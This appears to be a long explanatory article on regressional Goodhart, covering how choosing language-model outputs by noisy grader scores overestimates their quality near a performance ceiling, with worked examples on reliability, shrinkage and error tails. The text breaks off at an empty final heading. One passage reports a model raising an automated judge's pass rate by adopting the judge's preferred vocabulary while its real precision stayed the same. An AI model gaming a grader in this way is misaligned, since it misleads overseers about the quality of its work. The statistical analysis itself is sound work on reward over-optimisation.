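# Regressional Goodhart near a performance ceiling: selecting on noisy grader scores

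## What it means to select on a noisy score

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect of choosing among options by an imperfect measurement. The highest-scoring options tend to owe part of their lead to measurement error, so on average they are worse than their scores indicate. The effect matters in machine learning because developers use scores from graders that make mistakes to pick a language model's answers and to train the model. It matters most when the answers are already about as good as the task allows, because their true differences are then small, while the grader's mistakes may be as large as before.

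Suppose a language model writes sixteen answers to one question. On a scale of 0 to 100, their true quality averages 92, with a standard deviation of half a point. A second model scores each answer, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and are too high as often as too low. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

If both spreads are normally distributed, that highest mark will average about 96.5, and the answer that received it will be worth about 92.2 on average. The largest of sixteen normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and nearly all of the spread in these marks comes from the grader. The winner's mark therefore exceeds the pool average by 4.5 points, of which 4.3 are error, even though the grader is unbiased and nobody has tricked it.

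Decision analysts call a version of this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is largest when the options' true values are nearly equal, and it shrinks as those values move apart. This pattern held after Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that fixed a faulty simulation in the paper.

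### The parts of a score

A grader is whatever assigns the number: a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a language model marking by a rubric, a test suite or a person. The number is the score, U. True quality, V, is how well the output does the task as intended, which is what the grader tries to measure. The error, X, is the difference between them, so

U = V + X.

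This equation defines X as whatever is left after subtracting quality from the score, so it holds without any assumptions. We make assumptions when we claim something about X, for instance that it averages zero, or that its distribution is the same at every level of quality (independent error). Most disagreements about how far to trust a score are about the properties of X.

V is an idealisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that researchers have to approximate it with independently written tests or expert review, which are also imperfect. The size of the error X also depends on how one aligns the scales of the score and V. Wahi gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking perfect. Only error that varies between outputs can change which one is selected.

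The ceiling is the highest true quality the task allows, and performance is near the ceiling when most outputs are close to that quality. If 93 were the best anyone could do on the question above, the sixteen answers would be near the ceiling.

A standard deviation of 2.5 points is realistic for a language model marking long pieces of work. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated laboratories, a judge marked the same runs three times with identical inputs. The standard deviation of a task score was 2.4 points out of 100 for one agent's runs and 2.8 for another's. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), one model writes a data analysis, another marks it on a 26-item rubric, and the writer revises it twice. When the same grader marked the same final submission three times, the marks differed by almost 4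 percentage points on average. In the third round, 51% of the score changes were smaller than the variation between the grader's repeat marks. Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but the scores alone cannot show which.

Part of the variation arises because language models sample their outputs, so grading the same submission again can give a different score. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, notes that this problem is worse when a submission passes only if every relevant item passes, because a change in one item can reverse the verdict. Human graders also differ. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution were 23.9 raw points apart on average, though this compares different reviewers rather than repeated marking by one person.

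Some graders are much more consistent. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports a grading agent that gave 553 of 556 rubric items the same label in three separate runs. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay marking, reports that two models that correlated equally well with human scores disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. It also reports that averaging a judge's repeated marks makes them stable but not more accurate. Averaging removes fresh noise, which varies between markings, but leaves stable error, which is the same each time.

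### Three ways to act on a score

The simplest selection rule is a threshold, which keeps every output that scores at least c and discards the rest. A developer applies this rule when filtering model-written examples before training on them.

In best-of-N, the procedure in the opening example, the model draws N outputs, the grader scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this procedure by the winner's position in the score distribution. The fraction u of the model's outputs that score below the winner has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. A grader that is accurate on most outputs can therefore still lead to a bad choice if its mistakes are among the top scores. The choice depends only on the order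 of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order has no effect.

Best-of-N and a threshold select outputs with similar average scores when they keep a similar fraction of outputs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of sixteen outputs averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the outputs kept by a threshold that passes one in sixteen average 1.97.

Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights to make outputs that the grader scores highly more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If one output scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the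 other rises by a factor of e^(1/β), whether the point came from V or from X. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it uses the same scores.

Best-of-N can be measured on the same KL scale as training. Wahi cites a bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on how far it can move the output distribution, which is 1.84 nats for sixteen draws. But training can make a model often produce outputs that the starting model would almost never have written, while best-of-N only chooses among outputs the starting model wrote. A weight update also affects every later answer rather than just one, so whether the grader's errors recur matters much more in training.

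### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in 1975 while writing about UK monetary policy. According to the law, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart (2006) used the same wording again to examine the European Central Bank's monetary strategy. People now apply the law far more loosely, to almost any case in which pursuing a number fails to achieve what the number was meant to measure.

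*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that loose use of the term "Goodhart's law" conflates. In the paper's setting, the "regulator" is whoever makes the choice. The regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric.

| Variant | What separates the metric from the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the metric also selects for its noise | The top-marked of sixteen near-equal answers |
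| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship | A teacher alters the grades, and the pupils have learned no more |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with different goals, exploits the metric | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

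Their model of the regressional variant sets the metric U equal to the goal V plus a noise term X, which is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Their regulator keeps every output with U ≥ c. An output that clears a high threshold probably has a high V, and probably a high X too, so its V is predictably smaller than its U. A nonzero μ shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the choice. The selection effect comes from the variance, so it occurs even when the error is unbiased.

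Of the other variants, the extremal one also requires the relationship between score and quality to change at high scores, and the causal and adversarial ones require somebody to act on the system. Wahi describes a case closest to the causal variant. A revision to a standing prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge passed a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The gain came from a systematic weakness in the judge, not from a larger or luckier sample. In practice the mechanisms mix, and it is seldom possible to tell from a rising score alone which one is at work.

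The regressional variant arguably hardly counts as Goodhart's law, because in the normal model the relationship between score and quality doesn't collapse. The average quality at each score lies on the same straight line before and after selection, and the developer has only moved along it. The correlation does weaken among the selected outputs, because their scores are so similar. If score and quality correlate at 0.8 across all outputs, they correlate at only about 0.45 among the sixteenth with the highest scores. Whether that counts as a collapse is a matter of taste. The practical difference from the other variants is more important. With independent normal error, the output with the higher score is still expected to be better, even though its score is an overestimate, whereas under the other variants a higher score can mean a worse output. The winner among the sixteen answers beat the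 pool average by 0.2 points, which is a small gain for fifteen extra answers but does no harm.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with any grader that gives different scores to equally good outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant call it impossible to avoid with any inexact metric, which is slightly too strong because, as Wahi's constant shows, an inexact metric can still rank every output correctly. People can still avoid being misled by the effect. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* accepts that it is unavoidable when someone optimises without constraint, but classes regressional and extremal failures as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to prevent.

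### A ceiling on quality and a cap on the score

The ceiling is a limit on V. A grader may also have a cap, the highest score it can give, which is a limit on U. The two are easy to confuse because both make an average score stop rising, but they affect selection differently.

If quality has a ceiling but the score has no cap, as with a reward model whose output is unbounded, stronger selection keeps raising the selected scores even as quality nears its ceiling. A growing share of each increase must therefore be error.

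If outputs can reach the maximum score before they reach the performance ceiling, outputs of different quality can tie at the top. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example in which four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same top score. Choosing among them is then random and yields an average quality of about 0.74, although a candidate with a quality of 0.90 was available.

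Alexander's experiment appears to include both a cap on scores and a writer near its ceiling. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the cap as a grader, giving 100% to 51% of the submissions it marked. A run that began at 100% usually stayed there, since full marks left the writer little to act on. The cap also made Gemini look more consistent than it was. It gave a third of the submissions three identical marks, largely because its scores were already at the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 started at an average of 92% as a writer and finished at 95%, which suggests it was close to its ceiling. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the cap, because Opus 5.5 never gave more than 94% as a grader. A strict grader may therefore have a working cap below the official one, and an average in the nineties may partly reflect the highest scores that graders give.

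When the performance ceiling coincides with the maximum score, as on a 0-to-100 rubric where perfect work deserves exactly 100, the grader's error cannot be independent of quality. The grader can score a mediocre answer too high or too low, but any error on a perfect answer must lower its score.

When a developer's model is already near the ceiling and scores follow U = V + X, how much of a late gain in score is error depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. The point at which further selection stops raising true quality or begins to lower it depends on how often the grader makes very large errors and on whether those errors fall mostly on the worse outputs.

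## Why the noise share grows near the ceiling

The noise share is the fraction of a gain in score that is due to grader error. It depends on how much the outputs vary in true quality relative to how much the grader's errors vary. Outputs close to the ceiling differ less in true quality, so the noise share rises. It is easiest to calculate when quality and error are both normally distributed.

### From a score to an expected quality

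Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs is normal, with mean m (the pool average) and standard deviation σ_V. The grader adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_X. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X², and their reliability is

r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The expected quality of an output that scores u is then

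E[V | U = u] = m + r(u − m).

So an output that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 10r points better than average.

If quality and error have the same spread, we can't tell from their sum which contributed more, so by symmetry each accounts for half of the score's excess over the mean on average. If quality has nine times the variance of error, V can be treated as the sum of nine independent pieces, each as variable as X. X and the nine pieces then each account for a tenth of the excess on average, so quality accounts for nine tenths, and r is 0.9.

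This discount applies even when the grader is unbiased. An unbiased grader gives outputs of quality v an average score of v, but outputs that score u do not necessarily have an average quality of u. Fairly good outputs are much more common than excellent ones, so a high score comes more often from a fairly good output with a lucky error than from an excellent output with an unlucky one. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) makes the same point about exams. The line that predicts observed scores from true scores has a slope of one, but the line that predicts true scores from observed scores is not its inverse.

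Brennan discusses the psychologist Truman Kelley's formula for estimating a pupil's true score. It is the equation above written as a weighted average, (1 − r)m + ru. The estimate is the group mean when the reliability is zero and the pupil's own score when it is one. Reliability is the square of the correlation between score and quality, so a grader whose scores correlate with quality at 0.8 has a reliability of 0.64.

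### What the best of N gains

Let κ_N be the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for sixteen, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. (The common approximation √(2 ln N) is much too high at small N: it gives 2.35 for sixteen.) The highest of N scores therefore lies κ_N·σ_U above the pool average, and the formula for expected quality divides that lead in two:

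- real gain = r·κ_N·σ_U
- error = (1 − r)·κ_N·σ_U

With normal distributions and fixed variances, the noise share is 1 − r, which does not depend on N, so selecting harder does not make luck a larger share of the winner's lead. The best of a thousand outputs has a larger error on average than the best of four, but its real advantage is larger in the same proportion. The same holds for selection by a threshold, and for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength β, which raises average quality by σ_V²/β and average error by σ_X²/β.

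An output's expected quality depends on its own score, not on how many other outputs it outscored. Senn (2008) quotes the general principle from the statistician Philip Dawid that a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether someone picked the item in advance or because of its result. Dawid thought people might find this conclusion unwelcome and advised them to look hard at the prior distribution behind it, which here is the assumption that quality is normally distributed with a known mean and spread.

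Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring rewrite, and their experimental results come fairly close to it. They note that the split is the breeder's equation from genetics, R = h²S. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average in a trait, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is heritability, the genetic share of the trait's variance. If the heritability of fleece weight is 0.3 and a farmer breeds from sheep whose fleeces are 1 kg heavier than average, the lambs will grow fleeces about 0.3 kg heavier than average. Much of the parents' lead may come from good pasture, which the lambs don't inherit. Breeders also run into something like a ceiling, because after many generations a flock can use up its helpful genetic variation.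 Selection then achieves nothing, even though the animals still differ.

Under the normal model of quality, the noise share does not depend on N, but it can still grow near the ceiling for two reasons. The pool may change so that its outputs differ less in quality. Quality is also bounded. If the ceiling is 1 and the pool averages 0.94, no output can be more than 0.06 better than average, so under very strong selection the normal model fails and the noise share rises with N.

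### One grader at two stages of development

Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where perfect work is worth 1 and scores have no cap. The quality of the model's outputs averages 0.50 with a spread of 0.15 early in development, and 0.94 with a spread of 0.02 later. At each stage, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen outputs. The last column of the table gives the late-stage results when the grader marks each output sixteen times with independent errors and the developer averages the marks.

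| | Early | Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling, 16 marks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality spread (σ_V) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Error spread (σ_X) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Reliability (r) | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Gain in score | 0.280 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
| Real gain | 0.252 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Real gain with a perfect grader | 0.266 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Noise share | 10% | 86% | 28% |

Near the ceiling, selection raises scores about a third as much as it did early on, but it raises actual quality only about a twentieth as much. The grader is the same in the first two columns.

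The noise share rises steeply as the quality spread shrinks because it depends on the square of the ratio between the two spreads. If the quality spread is k times the error spread, the noise share is 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% when k is 3, 50% when k is 1 and 86% when k is 0.4. Once the quality spread is well below the error spread, halving it cuts the real gain to about a quarter. With a perfect grader, the gain would fall only by half, because the grader would still find the best output every time. The noise share rises even if the error spread shrinks, as long as it shrinks more slowly than the quality spread. If both shrank in proportion, a noise share of 10% would stay at 10%.

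Psychologists call this restriction of range. A test that ranks applicants well can rank the people a company actually hired badly, because they are so similar. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook on staff selection, gives a formula for it. In the notation used here, (1 − r)·σ_U², the error variance, is the same in both groups. A test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group therefore has a reliability of 0.87 in a group whose scores are twice as spread out. For a narrower spread, the same formula gives the drop in reliability from 0.90 early to 0.14 late.

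Narrowing the range by selecting on the score does not change the line that predicts quality from score, as the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates for job performance. The formula for expected quality therefore still applies with the same r. But near the ceiling the line becomes flatter, because the outputs come from a new pool with less variation in quality. In the example, a score one point above average used to predict quality 0.90 points above average, and it now predicts 0.14.

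A grader's measured reliability therefore depends on the pool of answers it scores. If a developer tests a grader on a mixture of weak and strong models, it will look more reliable than it is among sixteen answers from one strong model. A developer could also underestimate a grader's reliability by measuring its consistency only on outputs that the grader had already passed. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations by Sackett and colleagues in which restricting the range made raters look less reliable than they were, most of all when the selection was directly on the ratings.

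Reliability can be misleading even when measured on the right pool, if the pool includes occasional failures. Suppose 95% of outputs are close to the ceiling with a quality spread of 0.02, and the other 5% are failures worth half a point less. The failures increase the overall variance of quality, which raises the same grader's reliability to 83%. That figure mostly reflects the grader's ability to detect failures. Detecting them is useful, but almost any grader can do it. But the winner of best-of-sixteen comes from the good outputs, among which the reliability is still 14%.

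### Grading each output more than once

Averaging n marks of the same output divides the variance of fresh noise by n. With sixteen marks, the error spread in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 and the reliability rises to 0.72. The real gain rises from 0.013 to 0.030, close to the 0.035 that a perfect grader would achieve. But the gain in score falls from 0.095 to 0.042, so a developer who watched only the winning score would conclude that repeated grading had made selection worse.

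Psychologists reach the same result by lengthening a test. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives Spearman's formula, which says that if a test has reliability r, a test n times as long has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Doubling a test's length raises a reliability of 0.50 to 0.67, and using sixteen marks instead of one raises a reliability of 0.14 to 0.72.

Grading sixteen outputs sixteen times each takes 256 gradings, which the developer could instead use to grade 256 outputs once each. Near the ceiling, that would give a real gain of about 0.021, less than the 0.030 from repeated grading, and the model would have to write sixteen times as many outputs. Early in development, single marks were already reliable, so repeating them would raise the real gain only from 0.252 to 0.265, whereas grading 256 outputs would raise it to about 0.40. As the model improves, it therefore becomes better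 to grade each output more times than to grade more outputs.

All this assumes that the noise is fresh with each mark. Averaging does not reduce stable error, such as a grader's bias toward long answers. Suppose half of the error variance in the example is stable. Sixteen marks then raise the real gain from 0.013 to only 0.017, and a million marks would do no better. To reduce stable error, the developer needs to average over graders that make different mistakes, which helps only to the extent that their errors are unrelated.

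Stable error also makes graders look more reliable than they are. A natural way to measure reliability is to grade everything twice and correlate the two sets of scores, which Brennan notes was the original definition. This works only if the errors in the two gradings are independent. If half of the error variance is stable, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.57, although quality accounts for only 14% of the variance in the scores.

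Regrading only the winner also exposes fresh noise but can't distinguish a repeated mistake from real quality. If all the noise is fresh, the second mark is an unbiased measure of the winner's quality, and regression to the mean lowers the winner's mark, on average, from 0.095 above the pool average to 0.013 above it. If the second mark is hardly lower than the first, the winner may really be much better than the other outputs, or the grader may have made the same mistake twice.

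### The optimizer's curse

The calculations so far treat true quality as random, but Smith and Winkler worked with a fixed set of options, such as competing investments. In their simplest case, all options are equally valuable and the estimates have independent, unbiased normal errors. The expected disappointment is then κ_N times the standard deviation of the errors, where κ_N is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples, including their remark that equal values are in a sense the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not separate the options.

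Smith and Winkler published corrected figures for a choice among three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring values are three error spreads apart, the disappointment is 0.07 error spreads and the chance of picking the best option is 98%. When they are one error spread apart, the disappointment is 0.54 error spreads and the chance is 73%. As a model approaches the ceiling, the gaps between true values shrink relative to the error, so the disappointment grows and the chance of picking the best option falls.

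The proof does not assume normal distributions. The selected option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The selected option's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So the selected option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. The best option's average excess is zero, because its estimate is unbiased and it was not chosen using that estimate. The selected option's average excess is therefore zero or more.

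The errors don't have to be independent, but it matters a great deal whether they are. Ben-Haim reproduces an example with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the chooser picks an overestimated option each time. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the curse disappears. Hu and Tang divide the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. Only the specific part affects the ranking, so only that part should count when calculating the reliability of a choice among candidates.

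The winner's curse is closely related to the optimizer's curse. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bid tends to come from the builder who most underestimated the cost. That builder may then lose money on the job because the bid fixes the price, whereas the optimizer's curse by itself is only an overestimate of how good the chosen option is.

### When correcting the scores changes the choice

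As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which in the normal case means replacing u with m + r(u − m). Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the late example, the winner scores about 1.035 on average, which is above the ceiling on quality, and shrinkage reduces the estimate to 0.953.

Shrinkage removes the average overestimate, but it rescales the scores without reordering them, so the same output wins. No correction of this kind can recover the quality lost by selecting on noisy scores. Shrinkage is useful when the developer needs to know how good the winner is, for example to decide whether to run another round of selection.

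The output with the highest score may not be the best choice when errors differ between candidates, which is the more general case Smith and Winkler had in mind. Suppose one late output averages 0.97 over sixteen marks and another has a single mark of 1.00. The first has a reliability of 0.72 and an expected quality of 0.962, while the second has a reliability of 0.14 and an expected quality of 0.948, so the first is the better choice despite its lower score. If a careful grader marks half of the outputs and an erratic one marks the rest, most of the top scores will come from the erratic grader, but most of the outputs worth choosing will be ones the careful grader scored highly.

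A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label gives a noisy estimate of the box's contents. One estimate, of 50 coins, is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine could be off by nearly twenty, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes hold 45 coins each, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

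Shrinkage can also reorder candidates if they come from groups with different averages. Brennan notes that shrinking boys' scores toward the boys' mean and girls' scores toward the girls' mean will probably change the overall ranking, and that a pupil has as many estimated scores as groups they belong to. Similarly, a grader comparing outputs from two models could shrink each output's score toward its own model's average. That may well be more accurate, but someone has to choose the groups, and different choices can produce different winners.

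Shrinkage is right on average over all outputs with a given score, but it underestimates those that are truly exceptional. An output that is really 0.06 better than the late pool average will receive, on average, a shrunken estimate only 0.008 above it. Shrunken estimates do have smaller errors than raw scores, typically 0.019 compared with 0.05. But ignoring the grader and guessing the pool average for every output would give a typical error of 0.020, so a single score near the ceiling adds almost no information.

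Ben-Haim raises the main practical objection, asking where the prior distributions come from. With many outputs from one model, the developer can estimate them from the scores. The mean score estimates m, and the variance of the scores minus the error variance estimates σ_V². Online experimenters have a similar problem when they choose among many product changes, and they do use shrinkage. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports a shrinkage method with less bias than existing methods in simulations and in experiments at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

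Near the ceiling, the subtraction is hard to do accurately. In the late example, the scores have a variance of 0.0029, of which quality contributes 0.0004. A variance estimated from sixteen scores has a standard error of about 0.0011, nearly three times quality's contribution, so the estimated reliability could easily be zero or twice its real value. Combining the scores from hundreds of prompts makes the estimate usable, provided the spreads are similar across prompts.

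The grader's errors may be larger on some outputs than on others, and the developer may not know which. Multiplying every lead by the same r is then wrong, even if r is correct on average. A moderately high score is still good evidence of quality, but an extremely high score is also evidence that the output is one on which the grader makes large errors, so it should be discounted more heavily.

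## How the tails of the error decide what strong selection achieves

An extremely high score can be a sign of a large error even when the grader is equally reliable on every output. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With some tails, stronger selection keeps raising true quality, though slowly, while with others the improvement stops or is eventually lost. The results below all assume that the error is independent of quality, which is often untrue of real graders.

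### Light, exponential and heavy tails

An error has an exponential tail if its likelihood falls by the same factor with each additional point of error. The standard example is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). An error b points larger than another is e (about 2.7) times less likely, however large the smaller one is.

An error distribution's tail is light if it falls faster than any exponential, as the normal distribution's does, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, in which the chance of an error above x shrinks like x^(−ν), have heavy tails, as do the log-normal distribution and Student's t with ν degrees of freedom.

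The table gives the chance that an error lies more than two, five or ten standard deviations above zero, for three distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Error | Above 2 | Above 5 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 44 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10²³ |
| Laplace | 1 in 34 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

Three graders with these errors would have the same reliability and look much alike in an ordinary test. The heavy-tailed grader even makes slightly fewer errors larger than two standard deviations than the others do. The difference appears only among the extreme scores, which are the ones strong selection picks.

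Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise. Under this definition, exponential tails are light. The three-way division is more useful here because exponential tails lead to a different outcome from lighter or heavier tails.

Strictly speaking, the error of a grader that reads texts of limited length cannot have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many such texts and therefore a largest error. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. That seems reasonable, since a developer who draws a thousand outputs sees only the part of the tail that a thousand draws can reach.

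### Two explanations of an extreme score

An output that scores far above the rest may be excellent, with a moderately large error in its favour, or ordinary, with a larger error. Each extra point of quality attributed to it reduces the error needed to explain its score by one point. The more likely the smaller error is relative to the larger one, the more this favours the first explanation.

With normal error and a standard deviation of 1, an error of 2 is 12 times as likely as an error of 3, and an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a higher score is stronger evidence of high quality. With Laplace error and b = 1, the factor is 2.7 in both cases. With Student's t error and three degrees of freedom, the factor falls from 2.9 for errors of 2 and 3 to 1.5 for errors of 9 and 10, and to 1.04 for errors of 99 and 100. When a score requires an error that large, an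 error one point larger is almost as likely, so the score no longer distinguishes good outputs from ordinary ones.

People reason this way about bathroom scales. If a friend looks about 75 kg and the scale reads 77, the friend is probably a little heavier than they look. If it reads 700, the scale is broken, and the best estimate goes back to 75.

Gui and colleagues make this precise with the slope of the log density,

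ψ(x) = −d/dx log p_X(x),

where p_X is the density of the error. They call ψ the hazard slope. It is x/σ_X² for normal error, 1/b for positive Laplace errors and roughly (ν + 1)/x for large Student's t errors. If an output has score u, the odds that its quality is v′ rather than some lower value v are the odds in the pool multiplied by

exp( ∫ ψ(t) dt ), with t running from u − v′ to u − v.

The integral covers the range between the two errors that could explain the score. If ψ is large there, the score is strong evidence for the higher quality. If ψ is near zero there, the odds barely change from what they were in the pool.

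### Three outcomes when quality has a ceiling

Now let quality have a ceiling, v_max, and let the score rise without limit. If ψ settles at a value λ, every quality level v ends up with its original probability multiplied by e^(λv) and rescaled. Gui and colleagues prove that the expected quality of an output with an extreme score then approaches

A(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

This average equals the pool average m when λ is zero, and it rises towards v_max as λ grows. The three kinds of tail correspond to λ being infinite, positive but finite, and zero. As N increases, best-of-N approaches the same limits, because the winner's score keeps rising.

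| Error | ψ at large errors | Limit of selected quality | Path as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | The ceiling | Keeps rising, very slowly |
| Laplace | Stays at 1/b | A level between m and the ceiling | Rises, then levels off |
| Student's t | Falls to zero | The pool average, m | Rises, peaks, then loses the gain |

The "ceiling" in this theorem is the best quality that the pool can contain, which may be lower than the best the task allows.

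The same paper also gives the exact condition under which a higher score can mean lower expected quality. If ψ never decreases as the error grows, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. If ψ decreases anywhere, there is some pool with two quality levels in which expected quality falls as the score rises over part of the range. ψ never decreases for normal and Laplace errors, but it does for Student's t errors.

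Even with heavy tails, independent error can't make selection worse than drawing an output at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a blog post with proofs of several of these results, leaves the argument as an exercise. If the error is fixed at x, an output passes a threshold t only if its quality is at least t − x, and discarding the outputs below some quality can't lower the average quality. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall. It also holds for best-of-N, because the winner is in effect a random output from those that would score higher than the runner-up.

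Kwa and colleagues call the return to the pool average "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is rather strong, since the result is no worse than not selecting at all, but the developer loses all the gains from moderate selection.

### When nine answers in ten are correct

The formula is easiest to use when an answer is either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0). Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, so the odds before grading are 9 to 1. For an answer that scores u, they become

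9 × p_X(u − 1) / p_X(u),

because a right answer needs an error of u − 1 to reach that score and a wrong one needs an error of u. The table gives the resulting share of right answers at four scores. Its last column repeats the Student's t calculation with the error scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.5, to match the normal error. At the usual scale its standard deviation is 1.73.

| Score | Normal, σ_X = 0.5 | Laplace, b = 0.5 | Student's t, ν = 3 | Same, scaled to 0.5 |
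|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

With normal error, about one in 3,600 answers that score 2 is wrong. With Laplace error, the share of right answers stops rising at 98.5% once the score reaches 1, because a right answer is e² times as likely as a wrong one to get any given score from there up. With Student's t error, the share peaks at 96.6% near a score of 2.3 and then falls. Scaling the t error down raises the peak to 99.7% and makes the grader much better over the range where most scores lie, but at a score of 20 the original and scaled-down errors leave the grader equally uninformative.

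Some of these scores are much harder to reach than others. With normal error, about one answer in 50 scores above 2, and a score of 20 will never occur. With Student's t error at its usual scale, roughly one answer in 6,000 scores above 20. Under best-of-N selection with this t error, the top-scoring answer is right about 96% of the time with eleven draws and just under 93% with a thousand. With a million draws it is right 90.3% of the time, barely more often than an answer picked blindly.

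The noise share is nearly the same in all three cases. A score of 2 is 1.1 above the average score, but the true gain can't exceed 0.1 because 90% of the answers were already right. The noise share at that score is therefore 91% with normal error, 92% with Laplace and 94% with Student's t. But the answer is more than a hundred times as likely to be wrong with Student's t as with normal error.

With any unbounded error, the noise share approaches one as selection gets stronger, because quality has a ceiling and the score doesn't. The tail of the error determines only what happens to the small remaining gain in quality. With normal error, quality keeps rising slightly, though almost all of the gain in score is noise. With Laplace error, quality plateaus, and every further point of score is then error. With Student's t error, quality peaks and then falls, so each further point of score past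 the peak includes slightly more than a point of error. A developer who knew only that 95% of a gain was noise therefore couldn't tell whether to select harder or stop.

### Outputs of similar quality

Near the ceiling, where quality varies much less than the error does, the theory reduces to a simple approximation. The expected quality of an output with score u is about

m + σ_V²·ψ(u − m).

The variance of quality determines the size of every gain, and the hazard slope determines how the gain changes with the score. For normal error, the gain follows almost the same straight line as in the earlier normal model, with σ_V²/σ_X² in place of the reliability r. The two values are close when r is small.

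In the late-stage pool from the earlier example (quality spread 0.02, error spread 0.05), best-of-sixteen gained 0.013 with normal error, and best-of-a-thousand would gain about 0.024. If the error is Laplace with the same spread, the gain cannot exceed σ_V²/b = 0.011, however many outputs the developer draws. If the error is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an output that scores half a point above average is only about 0.003 better than average. The grader's reliability is 0.14 in all three cases.

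### How much selection it takes

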